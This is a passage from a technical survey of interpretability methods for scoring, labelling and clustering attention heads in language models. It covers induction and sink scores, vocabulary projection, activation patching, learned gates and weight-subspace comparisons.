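Tokens other than the first can also be sinks. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attended while the model read passages from novels. About 60% of their attention went to sinks, with a peak of 84% in layer 2. Oskin defined sinks broadly, to include newlines, the first 64 positions and any position that took more than 5% of the attention in a passage, which may have raised the total. But the first newline in a passage did resemble the start marker internally, with a residual-stream vector hundreds of times as long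 as the typical token's, so removing only the first token would leave that sink in place.

Feucht and colleagues used a method that needs no list of sinks. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position, then rescaled the row to sum to 1. If the first token's value vector is only 5% as long as the target's, the example head's weights become 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for the first token and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for the target. After rescaling, the target gets 0.83. This better reflects how much the head reads from each position, but it is no longer a pure pattern score because it also depends on the values.

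The comparison is even harder in models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, which add a learned sink to the softmax. This extra entry belongs to no token, so the weights on the actual tokens sum to less than 1. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that when this design was tested in another model, the learned sink absorbed most of the idle attention in some heads, while others continued to use the first token. In such a model, a low first-token score could mean either that a head is active or that its idle attention goes to the learned sink.

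### Random tokens against ordinary text

In an early example of random-token scoring, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-2 blocks of 100 random tokens, each block repeated once, and scored all 144 heads. They had already identified several heads by tracing how the model completes the Mary and John sentences, so the new scores served as a check.

| Role | Target distance | Heads already identified | Result on random tokens |
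|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 1 back | L4H11, L2H2 | The two highest scores |
| Induction | 99 back | L5H5, L6H9 | Both in the top five |
| Duplicate-token | 100 back | L3H0, L0H1 | Both in the top three |

Because the block length was fixed, the induction test alone could not rule out heads that always attend 99 positions back. However, L5H5 and L6H9 also attended to the induction target in the Mary and John sentences, where the distance was much shorter, so a fixed distance cannot explain their behaviour.

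The test on random tokens missed L0H10, which Wang and colleagues had also linked to duplicate detection. In ordinary web text, the head usually attended to the current token but switched to an earlier copy when the current token was a repeated name. Random tokens rarely contain names, so the test was unlikely to trigger this behaviour.

The test can also give a high score to heads whose main role is different. L9H6 and L9H9 help GPT-2 small copy the correct name to the end of the Mary and John sentences. *Some common confusion about induction heads* points out that both are also in the top 10% for induction on random tokens. It suggests that some heads respond to many cues in ordinary text and fall back on literal matching when random tokens remove those cues. This is a conjecture from one researcher's experience, but it would explain why a high induction score doesn't reliably show what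 a head usually does.

Luger and colleagues calculate the HeadVis induction score on ordinary text, so it reflects what the model might encounter, including names, quotations and repeated phrases. But a head may attend to the same token for reasons other than matching, and the score separates these from matching less cleanly than a test on random tokens does.

Scores on ordinary text also depend on how often words repeat. If "the" has appeared 20 times, its next appearance has 20 induction cells, and their average attention cannot exceed 0.05. Oskin avoids this by counting only the most recent copy. In the Mistral-7B census, 1.7% of the attention outside sinks went to the token after that copy, compared with 8.1% to the previous token. These shares include positions where the current token had not appeared before, so they understate how strongly induction heads respond when a match exists.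 They do show that literal induction accounts for a small part of what heads attend to in prose.

The same census found few specialists. Oskin divided attention outside sinks among twelve patterns, and the median head's most frequent pattern accounted for only 23% of that attention. Just one of the 1,024 heads came close to following a single pattern. A head can therefore look like a pure induction head on random tokens but like a mixture of several roles in a novel. It is best to publish both scores, because the random-token score measures what a head can do under controlled conditions, while the ordinary-text score measures how often it does something similar in practice.

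### Matches that both tests miss

Both tests identify induction cells by identical tokens, so they miss heads that match by meaning or sound. Luger and colleagues acknowledge that their induction score does not track these "fuzzy" matches. The head described earlier that matches "gleam" with "dream" scores nothing for attending to the line break after "dream", because the two words are different tokens. Other heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 match words across languages, words with opposite meanings, or family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". Testing on random tokens does not help, because it removes the meaningful relationships that these heads respond to.

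Defining an induction head by one matching token can leave out a substantial part of what makes its attention useful, even for literal repetition. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described replacing the attention patterns of heads in two-layer models with idealized ones. For a previous-token head, attending exactly to the previous token recovered 99% of the performance lost when the head was ablated, so that definition is nearly complete for those heads. For an induction head, a pattern based on the first token and exact one-token matches recovered only about 65%, and adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%.

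Heads that copy whole words pose a different problem because they attend to a different cell. Suppose a model splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane", and is about to repeat the word. An ordinary induction head attends to "window", the next token to copy. Feucht and colleagues found other heads that attend to "ane", where the model is more likely to have assembled the meaning of the whole word.

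To find these heads, Feucht and colleagues placed a word or name of several tokens after a block of random tokens, then repeated the block without it. They measured attention from the end of the second block to the last token of the missing word, and called this the last-token matching score. For comparison, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured attention to the first of them, as in an ordinary induction test. In Llama 2 7B, the heads that helped most to copy whole words tended to score highly on the last-token measure, while those that copied single tokens scored highly on the ordinary one. A few heads, such as L11H2, attended to both places. A catalogue that used only the ordinary score would miss many of the word-copying heads. Adding the second measure requires only a different set of target cells.

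## Scoring what a head writes and what it changes

A pattern score shows where a head attends, but not what it does with the information there. Suppose three heads have the same attention pattern, with 0.9 of their attention on an earlier "Mary". The first head's OV circuit copies the name and adds 2 to the logit for "Mary", which multiplies the odds of that token coming next by about 7.4. The second head's circuit suppresses the name and subtracts 2, which divides the odds by the same amount. The third head's value vector at "Mary" is so small that almost nothing reaches the residual stream. Earlier work mentioned in *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) linked some heads to suppressing repeated words.

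Researchers need to examine the output of such heads to tell them apart. They can translate it into words, copy it into another run of the model, or learn how far they can scale it down without hurting performance on a task.

### Translating a head's output into words

The unembedding matrix, which converts the residual stream into logits, contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a head's output with a token's vector is the amount the head adds directly to that token's logit, ignoring the final normalisation step. Vocabulary projection calculates this product for every token, using the head's output at one position, and ranks the tokens by the result. Researchers often call it the logit lens, a name from a 2020 blog post that applied the same idea to the whole residual stream.

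The method captures only a head's direct effect on the prediction. A previous-token head writes information for a later induction head to use, and that information need not resemble any word. A head whose top tokens look like nonsense may therefore still be important.

Ranked lists also tend to fill up with near-duplicates. In the made-up example below, a head's output is (3, 1), and the vocabulary has three tokens.

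| Token | Token's vector | Dot product with the output | Dot product after removing "December" |
|---|---|---|---|
| December | (1, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| Dec | (0.9, 0.1) | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| July | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Plain projection ranks "Dec" second, although "Dec" adds little beyond "December". Head Pursuit instead finds the best match, subtracts the part of the output that match explains, and searches the remainder. In the example, the remainder is (0, 1), so "July" comes second.

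Basile and colleagues apply this procedure to many prompts at once. At each step, the algorithm picks the token whose vector best matches the unexplained outputs across all the prompts, then refits all the tokens chosen so far. One step on one prompt is equivalent to the logit lens. On trivia questions, Basile and colleagues found heads in Mistral-7B with clear themes. The top five tokens for L25H14 were "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February", and those for L24H20 were nationalities such as "British" and "German".

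To find heads for a chosen topic, the researcher restricts the vocabulary to a list of relevant words and calculates the percentage of the variation in each head's output that those words can explain. The percentage doesn't depend on the size of the output, so a head that writes very little can score highly. The matching step also ignores the sign of the dot product, so a head that suppresses month names could score as well as one that promotes them.

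Changing the heads' outputs can show whether they promote or suppress a concept. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that describes images, Basile and colleagues reversed the sign of the outputs of the 16 top-ranked heads for colour, and colour words almost disappeared from the captions. Multiplying the outputs of the top 32 heads by five increased the number of colour words by more than 60%. These heads, as a group, therefore promote colour words.

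The ranking was also more specific than one based on the logit lens. Basile and colleagues reversed eight of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads, chosen for their match with country names. The model got noticeably worse at trivia questions whose answer was a country, while its performance on other questions declined more gradually. Reversing heads chosen with the logit lens damaged both kinds of answer equally, and reversing random heads from the same layers had no significant effect. However, reversing a head is a stronger intervention than ablating it, because it replaces the head's contribution with its opposite instead of just removing it.

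### Heads that name the task

Some heads write words that describe the model's task. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied these heads in 13 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, using 17 simple tasks such as naming a country's capital. Yang and colleagues call them lexical task heads, though "task-word heads" is plainer. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the output of L16H25 on the prompt "The capital city of Japan is" decodes to "cities", "towns" and the Chinese word for "city". The outputs of other heads, which they call retrieval heads, decode to the answer, "Tokyo".

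To identify task-word heads, Yang and colleagues wrote a list of words describing each task. A head qualifies on a prompt if at least one of its ten highest-ranked tokens is on the list. It receives the label if it qualifies on at least 10% of the prompts in a given style, so a labelled head can fail on as many as nine prompts out of ten. The threshold is still well above chance, since ten tokens drawn at random from Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 would include one from a list of 20 only about 0.16% of the time.

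The strongest evidence that these heads do more than copy words from the instructions comes from prompts that give only examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". L16H25 decodes to "cities" both on "The capital city of Japan is", where it could be copying "city", and on this example prompt, which contains neither word. On average, 73% of the task-word heads for a task in this model were the same for instructions and examples.

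Yang and colleagues then tested whether these outputs affect the model's answers. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task, scaled up the averages and inserted them into prompts that don't specify a task, such as "Japan:". This recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect. The wide range suggests that task words are only part of how models represent tasks. The method would miss any head that encodes the task in a form that doesn't translate into words.

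### Moving a head's output between runs

The test with bare prompts is an example of activation patching, which means copying an internal value from one run of a model into another run. Patching can measure indirect effects that vocabulary projection misses, because later layers respond to the copied value as they normally would.

Feucht and colleagues used patching to find heads that copy text in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B. Their token-copying score works as follows:

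1. Run the model on a clean prompt, which contains some random tokens, a second random span, and then the first tokens again. A model that copies well will now predict the first token of the span.
2. Make a corrupted prompt by replacing everything before the repetition with different random tokens, so that there is nothing to copy.
3. Run the corrupted prompt, but give one head the output that it had at the final position of the clean prompt.
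4. Record how much the probability of the missing token rises.

If r is the first token of the span, then

token-copying score = average of [P(r | corrupted prompt with the head patched) − P(r | corrupted prompt)].

The concept-copying score is used to find heads that carry a whole word. Suppose the model splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". The clean prompt contains "waxwing" in place of the random span, and both prompts now end with "w". Feucht and colleagues patch the head's output one position earlier, just before "w", and measure the change in the probability of "ax" at the end. They do not score "w" because a head that copies single tokens would also promote it. A head that promotes "ax" probably carries information about the whole word.

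As a check, they measured whether heads also promoted the second token of a random span. The largest effects for random spans were at most a third as large as those for real names, so the top concept-copying heads were not just copying any string of tokens.

The two scores pick out mostly different heads. The scores were negatively correlated in three of the models and uncorrelated in Llama 3 8B. Feucht and colleagues call the high-scoring heads token induction heads and concept induction heads.

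Each score can also be compared with the previous section's attention-based score for the same behaviour. In Llama 2 7B, the correlation was 0.63 for token copying and 0.44 for concept copying. Squaring these figures shows that attention accounts for about 40% of the variation in token-copying scores and 19% in concept-copying scores. The correlations were statistically significant in all four models, but a catalogue based on attention alone would rank many heads differently.

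Patching one head usually has a small effect. Patching L14H1, the top concept-copying head in Llama 2 7B, raised the target's probability by only 0.0011, roughly ten times the second-ranked head's score. The scores are therefore more useful for ranking heads than for judging how much each one matters.

Ablating groups of top-ranked heads produced much clearer effects. In Llama 2 7B, removing token induction heads stopped the model from copying nonsense, but it could still translate words and give synonyms. Removing concept induction heads had the opposite effect. With 32 token induction heads ablated, the model paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated exactly.

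The division was less clear in some of the other models. In Pythia 6.9B, ablating token induction heads also impaired performance on translation and synonym tasks. Feucht and colleagues had no good explanation, but suggested that the two roles may be partly fused because Pythia was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others.

Concept induction heads seem to carry meaning independently of language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of the top 80 such heads in Llama 2 7B while the model was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian. When they inserted these outputs into a prompt that asked it to translate a Japanese word into Chinese, the model produced the Chinese word for "child".

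### Function-vector heads

Patching can also find heads that carry information about the task rather than the content. Yin and Steinhardt looked for these heads in 12 models, using a score that Eric Todd and colleagues developed. For each task, such as giving antonyms, they averaged a head's output over 100 prompts that each contained ten correct examples and a question. Averaging removes most information about particular words and leaves what the prompts have in common. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompts no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced the head's output on these prompts with the average. The function-vector score is the resulting increase in the probability of the correct answer, averaged over many tasks.

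Few of the top function-vector heads were also top induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by function-vector score with the top 2% by induction score, and found no overlap in seven models and 5–15% overlap in the rest. The scores were still related, since in most models the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

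This correlation matters when researchers try to identify which heads are responsible for few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples. Yin and Steinhardt found, as earlier studies had, that ablating induction heads reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads. In larger models, most of that difference disappeared when they spared the top function-vector heads. Ablating function-vector heads still reduced accuracy sharply when they spared the top induction heads. Ablating the two groups had similar effects only in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters.

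The result is good evidence that heads that only perform induction contribute little to few-shot learning in larger models. It is weaker evidence about heads that do both, because sparing the top function-vector heads left them out of the test. The comparison is also somewhat biased towards function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on few-shot prompts but chose induction heads for their attention on random tokens. They reduced this bias by using separate tasks for scoring and testing, though the tasks were similar.

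Both function-vector heads and task-word heads carry information about a task, but Yang and colleagues found that the two sets barely overlap in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Function-vector heads are closer to concept induction heads. In each Llama model that Feucht and colleagues tested, the same head ranked first for both roles. The two roles still have different effects in translation. Patching function-vector heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one made Llama 2 7B translate the German word into English instead of Russian. The effect depended on the languages, and patching from Spanish–Italian into Japanese–Chinese did not switch the output to Italian.

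Some function-vector heads act as induction heads earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt scored seven Pythia models at eight points during training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads, such as L8H17 in Pythia 6.9B, had high induction scores early on, which declined as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction.

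Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector role. Alternatively, heads that start out performing induction may keep doing so while adding other behaviours, which would lower their average attention to the induction target. The stepping-stone account does not explain why some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout training, and the alternative does not easily explain why ablating function-vector heads with little sign of induction does so much damage. A more direct test would be to remove induction heads during training and check whether function-vector heads still develop.

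### Learning a gate for every head

Patching requires a researcher to choose a specific behaviour and construct prompts that isolate it, which is difficult for tasks such as solving varied maths problems. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, start from a dataset instead. Just before the output projection, they multiply each head's output by a gate G, which ranges from 0 (the head is removed) to 1 (the head is unchanged).

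The model's own weights stay fixed while training adjusts the gates to minimise

loss = −Σ log P(correct text | prompt, G) − λ Σ σ⁻¹(G).

The first term rewards gates that help the model predict the correct text. In the second term, σ⁻¹ increases with G and is clipped to keep it within limits. A positive λ pushes gates gently towards 1, and a negative λ pushes them towards 0.

This push is necessary because a gate near 1 could mean either that the head is essential or that removing it makes no difference. Nam and colleagues first train the gates with λ = 0, then continue from that point in two separate runs. One run favours keeping heads and gives a gate G⁺ for each head. The other favours removing them and gives G⁻. The table shows the resulting scores for three invented heads.

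| G⁺ | G⁻ | Facilitation: G⁻ | Interference: 1 − G⁺ | Irrelevance: G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 | Facilitating |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Interfering |
| 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.93 | Irrelevant |

A facilitating head stays on even when λ pushes toward removing it, and an interfering head stays off even when λ pushes toward keeping it. An irrelevant head is on or off depending on the direction in which λ pushes.

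Nam and colleagues applied this method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, then ablated heads in order of their scores. As expected, removing facilitating heads made the correct text less likely, removing interfering heads made it more likely, and removing irrelevant heads changed little. About 26% of heads had a facilitation score of at least 0.5 on questions about syntax, 27% on common-sense questions and 53% on maths.

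The label for an individual head is much less stable. Nam and colleagues trained the gates ten times for each model and dataset, changing only the random seed for the gates. The table shows how many heads in Llama 3.1 8B had a facilitation score of at least 0.5.

| Dataset | In all ten fits | In at least one fit |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Maths | 25.3% | 75.0% |

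One likely reason is that models have spare capacity. If two heads can do the same job, pressure to remove heads may switch off either one, and the other then looks essential. "Irrelevant" therefore means that the model can do without a head as long as certain others remain. A catalogue that uses this method should report how often a head received each label over several fits.

Gates also reveal little about what a head does, since a head could help with maths by reading English, tracking the steps of a calculation or formatting the answer. Nam and colleagues partly address this with a contrastive version, which trains one set of gates to preserve performance on one form of a task while destroying it on another. For example, they trained gates on five tasks to preserve the ability to follow written instructions while removing the ability to learn from examples, then tested them on a sixth.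 When the sixth task was turning singular nouns into plurals, accuracy fell from 98% to 0% with examples, but also from 98% to 21% with instructions. Gates trained to do the reverse reduced accuracy with instructions to 0%, and accuracy with examples only to 92%.

These results are compatible with the finding that instructions and examples share 73% of their task-word heads. Contrastive gating searches for heads that are necessary for one format but not the other, and it can find them even if the formats share many other heads. The large drop from 98% to 21% also suggests that some of the heads it removed were shared.

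### Cost and dependence on the task

| Score | Computation | What the researcher has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary projection | One run per prompt covers every head | Prompts, and a word list for automatic labels |
| Head Pursuit | The same runs, plus a fitting procedure for each head | Prompts, and a word list for each topic |
| Patching | An extra run for every combination of head and prompt | Clean and corrupted prompts, and a target token |
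| Learned gates | Three rounds of training for each fit, and several fits | A dataset with correct text to predict |

Patching a whole catalogue takes more computation than applying any other method. Calculating the concept-copying score for Llama 2 7B took about a million patched runs, one for each pairing of 1,024 names with 1,024 heads. At the same rate, the more than 36,000 heads on Neuronpedia would need about 37 million runs for this score alone. Attribution methods can avoid much of this computation by tracing an output back through the model to estimate all the heads' contributions together. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja et al., 2025) used one to tell apart heads that retrieve information from the prompt and heads that store facts about people, places and other entities.

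Learned gates take less compute than patching because training adjusts all of them at once. Each head adds only one number to learn, so a fit takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters, and running the ten fits needed to check stability is still practical.

All of these scores depend on the text used to compute them. Even vocabulary projection, which needs no target answer, can give different results for the same head. L16H25 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct decodes to "cities" when the task is to name a capital, but to "companies" when the task is to name a product's manufacturer. Averaging over dozens of tasks, as Yin and Steinhardt did, makes a patching score less dependent on any one task, but the score still covers only tasks that fit the same prompt format.

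Gates depend on the task most directly, because their labels have no meaning without a dataset. This can be an advantage when the dataset is of interest. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (October 2026), for instance, uses the same three roles to study overconfident errors. For a general catalogue, Nam and colleagues' comparison suggests using gates and patching together. They argue that patching rarely flags an unimportant head but misses many important ones, while gating does the reverse. A researcher can therefore use gates to narrow down the candidates before designing patching tests to find out what each head does.

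## Grouping heads without a fixed list of roles

A fixed list of scores can find only roles that someone has already described. A typical catalogue has no score for rhyme, for instance, so it would miss the rhyme-matching head in Claude Haiku 3.5. The alternative is to measure how similar heads are to each other, group the similar ones and then work out what each group does.

Researchers first grouped heads without a fixed list of roles in BERT, an older Google model that reads a whole passage at once. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues compared every pair of heads using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two rows of attention weights are identical and grows as they differ. For example, the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have a divergence of 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a two-dimensional map of these distances, the heads formed several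 clear clusters, and heads in the same layer were often close together.

This method compares attention weights cell by cell, so both heads must be given the same tokens. Two models that split a text differently produce attention tables of different sizes, whose cells can't be matched. Summarising each pattern with a fixed set of numbers avoids this problem. *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) used 21 numbers per head, describing how much attention falls within windows of various lengths and on special tokens. The resulting groups included "dense" heads, which spread their attention widely, and "vertical" heads, which attend to the same few tokens from every position.

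### A shared map of heads from several models

The project *Motifs in Attention Patterns of Large Language Models* uses summary numbers to place heads from several models on one map. Its pipeline has five steps:

1. Run each model on varied prompts and save the attention patterns.
2. Calculate handcrafted features of each pattern. Possible features include the average distance to the attended token and the share of attention on the first token.
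3. Put the features on a common scale, then use principal component analysis to combine overlapping features into a smaller number of axes. Without the common scale, a distance of 200 tokens would swamp a share of 0.2.
4. Treat each pattern as a point on these axes. A head that has read 100 prompts becomes a cloud of 100 points, and the distance between two clouds measures how different the heads are.
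5. Use the distances to place every head on a map, with similar heads close together.

Using a cloud of points instead of their average preserves information about how a head varies across prompts, as long as the distance between clouds takes that variation into account. Suppose one head always gives the first token 0.5 of its attention, while another gives it 0.1 on half the prompts and 0.9 on the rest. Both clouds are centred at 0.5, so the distance between their centres is zero. But the points must move 0.4 on average to turn one cloud into the other, so a distance based on that movement would separate the two heads.

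The project's tools also let users look at known classes of heads. If the map works, induction heads from different models should lie near one another and apart from previous-token heads. Unlabelled heads near the induction heads would then be candidates for the same role. This grouping is weaker evidence that the map works if the designers included a feature that detects induction, because the map would then separate induction heads by construction.

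The project appears to have no paper. Its main page does not specify the models, features or distance measure, and gives no figures for how well the map separates known classes. For now, it is more useful for exploring heads than as evidence that particular groups exist.

### Learning the features from attention patterns

Handcrafted features can miss patterns their designers did not anticipate. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a neural network to summarise the patterns. They studied three sizes of StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, on Java files that were not in the models' training data.

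Each text had 256 tokens, so every attention pattern was a 256 × 256 table that the network could treat as a greyscale image. Katzy and colleagues divided each image into square patches, hid half of them and trained the network to reconstruct the hidden ones. They first took the logarithm of the attention weights, because otherwise the few tokens that receive most of the attention would dominate training. After training on 72 million patterns, the network could summarise any pattern in 512 numbers.

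Katzy and colleagues then ran StarCoder2 on 11 tasks with 10,000 samples each. Ten were Java tasks, such as predicting a variable name or a closing bracket, and the eleventh used random tokens. This gave about 110,000 patterns per head. For each head separately, they compressed each pattern's summary to eight numbers and ran HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points without a preset number of groups.

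The resulting clusters are groups of attention patterns within one head, not groups of heads. A head with four clusters has four recurring ways of distributing its attention. Most heads in the 3-billion-parameter model had only a few clusters. Heads varied most in the 7-billion-parameter model, especially in its later layers, and fewer heads in the 15-billion-parameter model were as varied. Katzy and colleagues suggest that some heads become more varied as models grow, but the evidence for a trend is weak because it comes from three models and the middle-sized one had the most variety.

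The clusters do show that many heads change their pattern with the input. Some heads produced square blocks with strong diagonals on Java code, but Katzy and colleagues saw no such blocks on random tokens. A classifier that knew only which cluster each head's pattern fell into could also predict whether the model's next token would be correct, with 55% to 70% accuracy depending on the task. Guessing would be right about half the time, because Katzy and colleagues had balanced the correct and incorrect samples.

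They also used the classifier to choose heads to ablate. In predicting line endings, removing a small number of heads from the largest model produced a net gain of up to 271 correct answers in 2,000 attempts. The model had originally got half of those attempts wrong, so the gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Removing several hundred of the selected heads made performance collapse.

The method still depends on how the network represents an image. It grouped patterns sensibly when the same diagonal lines appeared in different places, but put similar square blocks of different sizes into separate clusters. Katzy and colleagues attribute this to training the network on whole images, and suggest that a network that detects small local shapes might do better.

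A simpler way to find unfamiliar heads is to rank them. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) calculated how each head behaves on average for each pair of tokens across a large body of text, then ranked heads by how far they departed from that average in particular contexts. The top-ranked heads included some already known for in-context learning and others that track position or content.

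### Comparing weights with the projection kernel

Heads can also be similar in their weights, which do not depend on the choice of prompts. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira compared the parts of the residual stream that different heads read from and write to. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, but a head's W_Q, W_K and W_V each read from only a 64-dimensional subspace of it, and its W_O can write only to a subspace of the same size.

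The projection kernel measures how much two of these subspaces overlap. It starts with the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. It then finds the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to those already used, and continues until it has 64 angles, θ₁ to θ₆₄. The score is

PK = Σ cos² θᵢ.

Identical subspaces score 64, and completely perpendicular ones score 0. In three dimensions, two planes that cross at 60° share a line, so their angles are 0° and 60°. Their score is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, out of a maximum of 2.

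The kernel compares subspaces, so its score stays the same when a change to W_Q and a compensating change to W_K leave the head's behaviour unchanged. But it doesn't measure how strongly a head uses each direction or how the head combines them, so two heads can behave differently even if their subspaces are identical.

Comparing an earlier head's output subspace with a later head's query, key or value subspace indicates whether the later head can read what the earlier one writes. Comparing the same type of matrix in two heads, such as W_Q with W_Q, indicates whether the heads handle similar information. Even two random subspaces of this size would overlap, with a score of about 64² / 768 = 5.3 and a standard deviation of about 0.1. Yamagiwa and colleagues warn against using this baseline for strict significance tests, because the scores of real weights vary by a different amount even when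 the weights appear to have little structure.

The kernel was tested on heads with known roles in completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. GPT-2 small has 36 such heads out of 144. One test ranked pairs of heads by how much what one head writes overlaps with what the other reads, and checked whether the labelled heads appeared near the top. Another ranked pairs by the similarity of their matrices, and checked whether the two heads in each top pair had the same role.

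Two measures summarise the results. PR-AUC is roughly the average share of correct picks as one moves down the ranking. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct pair ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so a random ranking scores about 0.5.

| Model | Finding labelled heads (PR-AUC) | Best other measure on that test | Matching roles (PR-AUC) | Matching roles (ROC-AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
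| GPT-2 small | 0.395 | 0.356 | 0.047 | 0.809 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.268 | 0.224 | 0.027 | 0.866 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | 0.251 | 0.222 | 0.032 | 0.781 |

The projection kernel had the highest PR-AUC on both tests in all three models. Its advantage on the first test was modest, and picking heads at random in GPT-2 small would score about 0.25. On the role-matching test, its PR-AUC was low despite a high ROC-AUC because correct pairs are so rare. Induction heads, for instance, account for only 15 of GPT-2 small's 10,296 pairs. The kernel usually ranks a correct pair above an incorrect one, but most of the pairs near the top still contain heads with different roles. Similar weights therefore justify examining two heads together, but not giving them the same label.

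The kernel was more successful at singling out an unlabelled head for study. L4H7 in GPT-2 small had unusually high overlap with many earlier and later heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues guessed that it attends mainly to the current token and passes information along. They found the head by comparing weights, but had to run the model and measure the head's attention pattern to confirm the first part of the guess.

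Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) also used weights to suggest descriptions in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*. They split each head's QK circuit into pairs of directions, one for the current token and one for the attended token, and had a language model describe the text that most strongly activates each direction. For one pair in L11H25 of Llama 3.2 1B, one description was festivals and the other was months, holidays and seasonal events. Removing that pair from the weights disrupted the head's attention between "pumpkin" and "Halloween". This intervention matters because automated methods can produce plausible descriptions even for random directions, as Cho and colleagues point out.

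### What a cluster says about a role

Clustering heads by their attention patterns, like scoring them by pattern, doesn't account for what they write to the residual stream, so a head that promotes a word and one that suppresses it can end up in the same cluster. Comparing the heads' OV circuits can separate them.

The choice of features also shapes the groups. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) studied how two protein models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, recognise repeated stretches of amino acids. The researchers noticed three behaviours in example patterns from ESM-3 and defined seven features, three of which measured those behaviours directly. Clustering 149 heads on these features gave 99 that attend at fixed distances, 43 that favour particular amino acids and seven induction heads. The clusters are useful for checking that the behaviours are distinct and cover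 most of the selected heads, but they are much weaker evidence that no other roles exist, because a behaviour that none of the seven features measured could not form its own group.

Researchers also have to choose the number of groups. Pomerants and colleagues chose three for ESM-3 using standard statistics that measure how tight and well separated the clusters are, and three for ESM-C because those clusters were easier to interpret.

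The choice of distance can also change which heads appear most alike. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the projection kernel with the older composition score, which gives more weight to the directions a head uses most strongly. Across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the two rankings had correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, which researchers would examine first, the correlations were between −0.25 and 0.19.

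Weights and attention patterns agree even less closely. Cho and colleagues measured the distance between heads in Llama 3.2 1B using the strongest pair of directions in each QK circuit. Heads that were closer by this measure tended to have more similar attention patterns on 256 sentences, but the correlation was weak. Cho and colleagues suggest that the inputs to different layers may not be aligned well enough for a direct comparison.

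Because heads in the same layer often have similar attention, a cluster may partly reflect depth. *Attention Head Labels*, a set of online notes, recommends checking whether groups remain distinct among heads from a single layer. It also helps to repeat the clustering on different data. *How Far Does BERT Look At* describes fitting the groups on random halves of the data and checking which assignments stayed the same. A cluster that changes with the data should not be used as a label, and even a stable one may reflect the chosen features.

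A cluster that recurs across many models may still matter little to performance. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) found, in all 17 models they tested, a group of heads that attends to the odd one out in a sequence. Removing such heads hurt performance less, on average, than removing random ones.

### Which methods can compare models

| Method | Basis of comparison | Can it compare heads in different models? |
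|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Attention weights, cell by cell | Only if both models split the text into the same tokens |
| Attention motifs | Features of attention patterns | Yes |
| Pinier and colleagues' profiles | Attention to matching items in shared prompts | Yes |
| Katzy and colleagues' network | Learned summaries of attention patterns | Possibly, but they clustered each head separately |
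| Projection kernel | Subspaces of the weights | Not without first aligning the models |
| Cho and colleagues' distance | Strongest directions in the QK circuit | Not without first aligning the models |

Katzy and colleagues tested whether a network trained on one StarCoder2 model could reconstruct patterns from another. Its error was up to about 10% higher between the two smaller models, and roughly 20% to 40% higher when the largest model was involved. A single network could therefore probably summarise heads from all three models for joint clustering. Other model families and text other than Java would need separate tests.

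The weight-based methods face a more basic obstacle. Direction 12 of the residual stream in one model has no particular relationship to direction 12 in another, and the streams may differ in width. For models of the same design, researchers can sometimes rotate one stream to match the other, as Li and Shen did when matching heads between training runs. Yamagiwa and colleagues instead repeated their tests in each model. The results show that the kernel is useful in all three models, but not which head in BLOOM-560M corresponds to which in GPT-2 small. Their method also has trouble with models such as Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, in which several heads share keys and values, because those heads tie on any comparison that uses the shared matrices.

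## From scores to a published catalogue

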